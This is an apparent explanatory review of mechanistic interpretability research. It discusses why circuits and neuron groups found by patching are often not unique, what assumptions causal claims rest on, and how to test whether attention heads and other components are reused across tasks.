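| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | | OR | AND |

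The gates in a circuit must also fit together, which rules out many combinations. Even so, the perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

The other search started from an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that could represent the steps of two XOR algorithms. To test a match, they patched the neurons with their values from another input, made the corresponding change to the step in the algorithm, and checked that the outputs agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Two different accounts of how one network works can therefore both pass a patching test perfectly.

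Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, so 85 overstates the number of separate routes. The circuits were also tested only for whether each works alone, and some would probably fail a test of completeness. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because they passed a test in which the experimenters changed the internal states.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

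Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models might also have fewer explanations, because they use the same components for many jobs. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

In the algorithm search, even a perfect match is uninformative if the mapping between neurons and steps can take any form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, but that assumes the network encodes the steps linearly.

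### Different circuits in the Pythia models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should output the target word next.

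The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and from a mixture of all four. They made three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions. On each set they ran ACDC, an algorithm that removes a connection if the output barely changes without it. This gave 75 circuits across the five models. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. In all five, removing the circuit brought accuracy below 0.5%.

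The circuits nevertheless looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Someone who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily conclude that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

Further tests gave little support for that conclusion. When the researchers took the core of connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one band, accuracy on the other bands improved 81–97% as much as on the band the connections came from. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits.

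They also patched the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output matched the donor's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the donor came from the same band. This evidence is weakened by their choice to report the layer where the patch worked best. In two of the four models that was the last layer, where copying the last token's state will almost certainly reproduce the donor's answer.

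In the largest model, circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the other way round. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure but worked across bands. This time, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

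#### Keeping connections that the circuit leaves out

A circuit's accuracy also depends on whether the experimenter keeps individual connections or a head's whole output when running it. Suppose head A feeds heads B, C and D, but the circuit includes only the connection from A to B. In an edge-level test, B receives A's output on the clean prompt, while C and D receive A's output on the corrupted prompt. In a source-level test, all three receive the clean output, because A belongs to the circuit.

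A source-level test can therefore restore much of the model that the circuit was supposed to do without. In the largest Pythia model, the core found in all five conditions was about 12% accurate at edge level and about 97% accurate at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. With the source-level test alone, the core would have looked almost sufficient, even though most of its accuracy came from connections outside it.

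Edge-level scores are not always lower than source-level scores. In the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. Source-level ablation does not test particular connections, so a claim about them still needs an edge-level test.

#### A task with two known routes

The Pythia tests might have found no difference between bands because they cannot detect one. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer it had memorised in training.

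Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. So before looking for circuits, the researchers knew that these six models used different components for the two rules.

| | Circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of combined connections in common | 79% | 21% |
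| Accuracy when tested on the other circuit's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

This time the circuits failed on each other's prompts, so the tests can detect different mechanisms when the difference is this large. The tests may still miss subtler differences in a pretrained model. The circuits also don't specify token positions, so the tests could miss two bands using the same connection at different positions.

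The circuits could differ because the search is unstable, because one mechanism can be cut down in several equally good ways, or because the model has separate routes to the same behaviour. The researchers found good evidence of the first two but consider the third unproven. Testing the third explanation would require ablating several of the circuits in the same model, separately and together.

### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

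Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the same task. They trained a search to find a small set of connections in GPT-2 small that performs the IOI task with every other connection set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about half as many. Across 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

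Some of this variety follows from arithmetic. If four connections add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the score of the right answer, the first and last together add 5, and so do the middle two. GPT-2 small has more than 30,000 connections, so a great many different sets can have nearly the same total effect. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove that circuits with little overlap exist if the effects approximately add and the right answer leads by a large enough margin.

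They conclude that the different circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their main tests don't establish this, because a circuit may behave differently once everything else is set to zero. For example, the smallest circuit they found has only three connections, from the input to the first MLP block, then to head L10H7, and then to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

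In the intact model, L10H7 is a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of the right name. It probably helps in the small circuit because the circuit gives it no information about where to attend. The head would then spread its attention evenly over the prompt and lower each name's score according to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up with the higher score. This would be a real way to solve the task, but not the way the head normally works.

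The three connections do matter in the full model, but only in combination. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could find one for each order of the names.

How much the circuits vary also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. With another search method, the two least similar IOI circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when the search scored circuits only on predicting the right name, and 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. A stricter test can rule out many alternatives, but it doesn't guarantee a unique circuit.

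#### One circuit, several mechanisms

Conversely, one faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. But a circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and one extracted from the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both single-task circuits.

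Different circuits can also explain the same behaviour within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of circuits from variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, which may mean that one mechanism includes the other. In the remaining 7, neither did.

Overlap predicted these results poorly. The pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts shared a median of 45% of their connections, more than the circuits that did the same job in the largest Pythia model. To find out whether two circuits represent different mechanisms, researchers need to test each on the other's prompts.

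### How many of the neurons are necessary?

Some papers present a group of neurons instead of a full circuit. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much of such a group is needed, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz measured the output by what the paper calls the margin, the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen wrong one.

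#### Neurons that matter for every question

The first study used ten two-option questions about capital cities in Qwen3-0.6B. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons by their effect under zero ablation. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and the same neurons also worked on new questions.

Zero ablation of the neurons had removed a constant signal that the model needs, not information about a particular city. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed, even if the other question had a different correct option. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question.

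The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this, because it only shows that the chosen neurons matter more than others.

#### From "Scar" to "Simba"

The second study used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", which requires the model to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz also asked the model only for the main character, and copied the activations of 12 neurons at the last token from this simpler question into the full one. If these activations promote the intermediate answer, the model should now prefer "Simba".

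Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and used those that each model could answer. An answer counted as flipped if the intermediate answer's logit became the higher of the two.

| Model | Questions used | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Also flipped by each of two subsets with no neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. On some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

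Two subsets that each flip the answer can be parts of the same mechanism. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and patching any of four neurons reduces the lead by 2. Any two neurons are then enough to flip the answer, so the four can be split into two successful pairs. If the lead were 7 logits, all four would be needed, even though each neuron's effect is the same.

The results fit this explanation. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets were much more common when the model's confidence was lower. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test.

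Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations copied from a two-step question unrelated to Simba also reduced the margin, by a median of 85–92% depending on the model. Yavuz identified the separate subsets only from the logits, without checking what the model wrote. The results apply to 12 preselected neurons in small models, and don't show how many neurons would be needed in the model Goodfire used.

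Yavuz recommends that papers report the original margin, the sizes of the subsets that work, and a control with values from other questions. Readers can then tell whether "these 12 neurons" means that all 12 are necessary or that they are one of many groups that would work.

### Why a good score does not identify a mechanism

A causal question is identified when the evidence, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one answer. When the evidence cannot distinguish between several answers, Joshi and colleagues call those answers an equivalence class. If the only evidence is that a circuit gives the right outputs, the 85 XOR circuits belong to the same class.

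A validation score, such as faithfulness, measures how well one proposed circuit explains a behaviour, but not how many other circuits would explain it equally well. Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. Both "4 and 6" and "3 and 7" fit perfectly, and measuring the total more precisely won't help us choose between them. If we also learn that the numbers differ by 2, only 4 and 6 remain.

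For a circuit, the extra information can come from a different experiment, such as removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model. It can also come from an assumption, such as that the model encodes each step linearly, but then the conclusion depends on that assumption even if the score is high.

Even when several circuits explain the same behaviour, some findings do not depend on which circuit is chosen. One is the effect of a residual patch on the tested prompts, which the experimenter measures directly. In the Pythia models, the connections chosen varied a lot between circuits, but the core found in all five conditions contained 85–100% of the known copying mechanism. The evidence can therefore support a claim about this mechanism even though it does not determine the rest of the circuit.

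Lin and Liu list three assumptions that researchers commonly make when they use patching to claim a mechanism:

- The circuit includes every route that the model uses for the behaviour.
- The patch does not work through a route that is normally inactive.
- The output measure captures the behaviour in question.

A large patch effect is compatible with the failure of any of these, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small show for the first.

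### Do papers state their assumptions?

In their audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu also checked whether each paper used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions the claim needs. They judged that five papers did so, three partly did, and two did not. Those two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, are mainly about how these methods fail. None of the ten included a full test that could have shown its assumptions to be false.

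In the larger audit, which covered 30 papers, the count was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the two coders. The coders agreed on 77% of papers for this question, but on only 57% for whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The first audit had a single coder. The counts do not show how common this mistake is in the field, because the samples were hand-picked and the larger audit used only abstracts.

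Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the method supports. They judged this largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Some researchers may use these words without intending the stronger claim.

Lin and Liu propose that any paper making a causal claim should do the following:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association.
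2. Name the method that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, give a test, show how the results would change without it, or describe a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu use the IOI paper as an example, saying it should have tested whether the circuit includes every route and whether patching activates others. This is a little unfair, because Wang and colleagues did test completeness and reported that the circuit failed the hardest test. Lin and Liu also fault them for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' objection about inactive routes, but that objection was published a year after the IOI paper. The proposal would still have helped readers by placing the failed test next to the claim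 it limits.

Stating an assumption does not make it true, and Lin and Liu accept that researchers could copy the same list into every paper. They want reviewers to distinguish real tests from routine wording. Another objection is that the field is too young for formal requirements. Lin and Liu reply that researchers already rely on these assumptions and can at least write them down.

### When does an explanation need to be unique?

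An explanation can be useful even if others fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation only has to predict what the model will do or help people control the model. They note that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds. Nanda (2025) reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for a larger goal, instead of trying to reverse-engineer models in full.

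This view suits work in which the result itself can be tested. If an edit stops a model from using a banned word on new prompts without damaging its other behaviour, it doesn't matter that a different edit would also have worked. The same is true of a probe that flags harmful requests, as long as it keeps working on the requests it is used to check.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the group of directions that represents a concept, without separating them. But editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual directions, because changing the whole group could alter related knowledge too.

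They also argue that the pragmatic view does not avoid the problem of identification. Two explanations can agree on every tested prompt and differ on new ones, so success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail later. Their example is edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rewords the question. More varied tests reduce this risk, but they can't cover every prompt.

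The pragmatic view is least suitable when someone wants to show that a model cannot do something. Suppose a developer finds a circuit that a model uses to write malicious code, ablates it, and sees the behaviour stop in testing. Another circuit might still produce malicious code on other prompts or after a little more training. The developer needs evidence that the rest of the model cannot do this, but doesn't need to know which circuit is the "real" one.

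## When is a set of components a reusable module?

Calling a set of components a module is a stronger claim than calling it a circuit, because the claim also applies to other tasks. The claim involves four properties, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Recurrence | Find the important components separately for many inputs of a task, and check that they are mostly the same. |
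| Importance | Ablate them, and check that this does more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. |
| Shared function | Check that they do the same job in another task. |
| Separability | Change them, and check that unrelated tasks still work. |

Patching components on many prompts from one family can show recurrence, but it does not test the other three properties. Noising comes closer than denoising to testing importance, but it still needs a comparison with random components. A single prompt family also provides no second task on which to check whether the components do the same job or whether intervening on them causes unwanted damage. Residual patching provides even weaker evidence because it does not isolate any components.

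### Recurrence and specificity in six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested recurrence, importance and separability in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions. They used 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and 200 others to measure accuracy.

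They found the circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both estimate every component's patch effect from gradients, which is much faster than patching each one. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, while RelP changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the network. In the main results, an example's circuit is the 10% of components with the highest scores, and a task's circuit contains every component in at least half of its examples' circuits.

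Recurrence is measured by a score called reuse, which here means reuse across examples of one task, not across tasks. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i and S is the task's circuit, then

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

For instance, if an example's circuit has 70 components and 62 of them are in the task's circuit, that example scores 0.886.

For importance, they set the task's circuit to zero and compared the result with zeroing a random set of components from outside it. The random set was meant to have the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

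necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / original accuracy

For separability, they compared a task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average fall from ablating each other task's circuit

A gap near zero means that the other circuits damage the task as much as its own does.

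| Components | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across examples but are not specific to their task. Circuits of neurons are much more specific but include only a small fraction of the neurons that matter on any one example. Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero gave the same pattern. Some circuits also mattered more to their task than others. For example, ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on IOI.

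#### Why the larger components are not specific

The EAP-IG circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, these blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits. A typical circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained more than 20 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and zeroing that many would probably ruin performance on almost any task. The small specificity gap is therefore weak evidence about whether the attention heads are specific.

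The size of these circuits also causes a problem for the random control. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks, so a random set drawn from outside the circuit can't contain any. The necessity scores for heads and MLP blocks may therefore be too high. The circuits found with RelP had fewer MLP blocks, but ablating them also did little more damage than ablating random sets.

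Li and Subramani then looked for task-specific components within the larger circuits. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components in both circuits from those in only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

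#### Disagreement between the methods

The two methods often found different circuits for the same task. On average, their circuits of heads and MLP blocks shared only 23% of their combined components. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. For neurons, the two methods' circuits shared only 16%. The contrast between larger components and neurons appeared with both methods, but a claim about which particular components make up a circuit would depend heavily on the method.

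#### Features and shared components

Li and Subramani repeated the study in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and the specificity gaps were 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy, respectively. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

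A search for recurring features can find what the prompts have in common and miss what produces the answer, as the IOI result shows. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top 10% of features greatly lowered the probability of the right name, though this ablation removed many more features. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples.

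They also examined the 17 components that appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which they did not analyse further. Of the three attention heads, one gave 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, a common default for heads with nothing relevant to attend to. Another gave 74% to the body of the prompt, including 34% to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in IOI sentences. This head may collect relevant tokens across tasks, but its attention alone does not show what it does with them.

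### Neurons shared within a domain

Larger models provide better evidence for separability. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated patch effects.

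Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Ablating the neurons selected for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most selective. Ablating them reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Ablating social reasoning neurons reduced accuracy by 7.9% on other social reasoning tasks and by 2.0% on tasks in other domains.

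These results support the claim that broad domains are separable, but they do not show that one fixed set of neurons serves a whole domain, since most of the selected neurons differed even between related tasks. Han and colleagues also did not report whether the same neurons mattered on individual examples, which is where the neuron circuits in the smaller models failed. And a neuron can matter for both arithmetic and code without doing the same thing in each.

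*Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar mix of sharing and specialisation among instruction-following tasks. Restoring 2,000 neurons selected for one of six tasks usually helped that task most, but also produced some recovery on the others.

### Heads shared by two tasks

The best-known evidence that a circuit is reused comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compares IOI with a coloured-objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A typical coloured-objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. Both tasks require the model to find a repeated word and copy an item from earlier in the prompt.

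Path patching showed that the circuits for IOI and the coloured-objects task share 25 of their combined 32 heads, or 78%. In both circuits, Mover heads copy the answer, and many of the same heads detect the repeated word. The circuits differ mainly in what directs the Mover heads' attention. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer it away from the repeated name. In the coloured-objects task, three Content Gatherer heads collect information from the question and direct it towards the right colour.

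Overlap was much lower with less similar tasks. Only 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit also appeared in the IOI circuit, and 4 appeared in the coloured-objects circuit. Of the 16 components in the capital-cities circuit, 4 appeared in both. These figures include MLP blocks and use a different denominator, so they cannot be compared directly with the 78%. But they suggest that the shared heads are not just heads that every task needs.

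#### Repairing one task with heads from another

GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the coloured-objects questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt the answer. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads and a Negative Mover head to attend to the two wrong colours.

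| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative Mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The researchers made the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours, so the higher accuracy does not show that the model could have solved the task this way by itself. The Mover heads' behaviour is better evidence. After this change, they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works in much the same way in both tasks.

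The inhibition heads are still not a general device for suppressing repeated items. In the coloured-objects task, they attended to colours that had not been repeated, and they did not suppress the wrong colours without intervention. The two tasks share these heads' effect on the Mover heads, but not the way in which what to suppress is selected.

Sharing was also less exact in larger models. Five of the ten most important heads for IOI were also among the ten most important for coloured objects in GPT-2 Large, but none were in GPT-2 XL. Still, four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as Mover heads in both tasks, and one acted as a Negative Mover. A head can therefore play the same role in a second task even when other heads matter more there.

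### Heads with recurring roles

Researchers have also identified types of head by what they do, without starting from one task's circuit. Induction heads, the most studied type, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In GPT-2 Medium, the same induction heads contribute to the IOI, coloured objects and greater-than tasks.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed a larger role for induction heads, as a main source of a model's ability to learn from earlier parts of its prompt. Part of the evidence came from ablating heads, but the paper warns that these results are hard to interpret. Ablating most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning, probably because the damaged model became worse at ordinary prediction, so context could improve its predictions more. The effect of ablating several heads together also wasn't the sum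 of their individual effects.

Later studies have questioned how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt's examples. It finds little overlap between the two sets and concludes that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. But function-vector heads also score fairly high on induction, so the two types are not completely separate.

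*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a useful control for such claims. It ablates the 2% of heads in each layer that most resemble induction heads and compares the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads. Without this comparison, a researcher knows that a head can do induction but not that the model relies on it.

#### Successor heads

Successor heads turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested for them in *Successor Heads* with eight kinds of list, including numbers, days, months and letters. They passed each item through the model's first MLP block and then through the part of a head that determines what it writes. A head qualified if, for more than half of the items tested, it favoured the correct next item over every other item in the list. They found such heads in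 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

This is good evidence of one function across different kinds of content. A further experiment in Pythia-1.4B tested whether the different lists use the same code for position. A learned method split each item's vector into a part for its position and a part for its list, so the position of "February" could be combined with the list of numbers to give "2". The method was not trained on Roman numerals but worked on them too, except for I, V and X, which the model can also read as letters.

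However, the successor head did not always produce the next item from these combined vectors, so the split may have missed something the head uses. Gould and colleagues also found that successor heads have other functions, so deleting one to stop a model from counting could disrupt unrelated behaviour.

### Shared location and shared function

When the same head appears in two circuits, both tasks use that head, but it may not do the same thing in each. Even if the circuits share far more heads than expected by chance, the overlap doesn't show that the shared heads have the same function in both tasks.

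*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) gives a way to calculate the overlap expected by chance. If a model has N heads and the researcher selects the top √N for each task, two random selections will share about one head on average. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share an average of 20²/384, or about 1.04 heads. An overlap of ten would be too large to be chance, but the shared heads could still be ones that every task needs. Measuring the overlap with unrelated tasks would test for this.

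It also matters whether the researcher tests the same components in both tasks. Searching separately in each task can find a good set of heads both times without showing that the first set matters in the second task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using strings of symbols followed by a yes-or-no answer, then tested the same heads on questions about which of two states had more written reports supporting it. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

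This shows that the heads matter in both tasks. But both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the heads might help produce either answer without weighing the evidence.

Different locations do not prove different functions either. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to reuse words from their prompts. Searches on different kinds of relation returned different heads, but some of the heads found for each relation also worked on other relations.

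#### The same heads reading different facts

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tested whether the same heads behave differently when the task changes. The prompts listed facts about connections between named points, such as whether A connects to B. The instruction asked the model to check either fact 1 or fact 2, while the facts stayed the same.

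They then changed the task inside Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B without changing the written instruction. To do this, they took the average difference between the states under the two instructions and added it at an early layer. On all 512 prompts where the two facts required opposite answers, both models switched to the answer for the other fact.

The same heads now responded to different information. The share of one late head's response that depended on fact 2 rose by 97.1 percentage points in Gemma and 91.8 in Qwen. The heads' effects on later heads changed too. Measurements from the current task predicted these effects better than an average over both tasks, with 53.6% less squared error in Gemma but only 5.0% less in Qwen.

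Whether this counts as one function or two depends on how a head's job is described. The head's function changed if its job is "respond to fact 1", but stayed the same if its job is "respond to the fact that the question asks about". A researcher should therefore describe the proposed job before running the experiment, in enough detail to make clear what result would count against it. The individual heads also made little difference to the answer. Restoring either of the two tested heads undid less than 2% of the edit's effect.

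One way to compare functions is to look at a head's outputs. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of prompting a model to do the same task. On average, 73% of a task's "lexical task heads" were the same for both, and these shared heads produced the same outputs either way. When different tasks used the same head, its outputs often differed.

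### Exchanging states between tasks

A stronger test copies a component's state from one task into another. If the component does the same job in both, the copied state should change the second task's answer in a way that makes sense for that task.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They asked the model to find the fruit in a list and saved the queries of certain attention heads at the end of the prompt. They then copied these queries into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. The heads now attended to the fruit in the new list instead of the vehicle. The two lists had no items in common, so the copied queries could not simply have contained the answer.

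The researchers selected the heads using questions about types of object, then used the same heads for other kinds of question. The score is the share of prompts on which the model chose the item matching the copied condition.

| Kind of condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhyme | 4.1% |

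The heads therefore seem to select items by meaning, but not by sound. The exchange also worked poorly when the question came before the list, because the model then relied more on marking matching items as it read them. So the order of the prompt affects whether the model uses these heads, even when the question and items are the same.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also exchanged states between tasks that do different things with the selected items, such as finding one and counting them. Suppose the first prompt asks for the fruit in a list, and the answer is "plum". The second asks how many vehicles are in another list, which contains three vehicles and two fruits. The effect of copying a component's state from the first prompt into the second depends on what that state carries:

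| What the copied state carries | Expected effect on the counting task |
|---|---|
| The condition "is a fruit", in a form that both tasks use | The answer changes from 3 to 2 |
| The first task's answer | The probability of "plum" rises |
| Information that only the first task uses | The answer stays at 3 |

A full experiment would include several comparisons. Copying in a state from another counting question about fruit shows how large the effect should be if the function is fully shared. Copying in a state from a prompt that asks for the vehicle should leave the answer at 3, and copying the states of random heads should not consistently change it to 2. The researcher should also run the exchange in the other direction, from counting to finding.

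If the exchange fails, the tasks might still use the same function but encode its input differently. If it succeeds, the copied state might still work through a route that the second task does not normally use, so evidence of reuse should also include showing that ablating the heads impairs performance on both tasks. Showing separability also requires ablating the same heads on tasks that involve no filtering, such as arithmetic, and checking that accuracy hardly changes.

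## Why does a patch not reveal a dictionary of features?

A residual patch copies a whole state, so its effect is the same no matter how we divide that state into features. Researchers usually divide it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE can produce features that are easy to describe and useful for editing a model, but patching cannot show that these features are the model's own units.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

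Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more features than its states have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few features are active at once. An SAE is trained on a large collection of saved states to recover these directions.

1. The encoder turns a state h into a code z, with one number for each feature: z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the k largest.
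2. The decoder rebuilds the state from the code: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z). The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and TopK SAEs can do without it.

Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild is the error term, e = h − ĥ.

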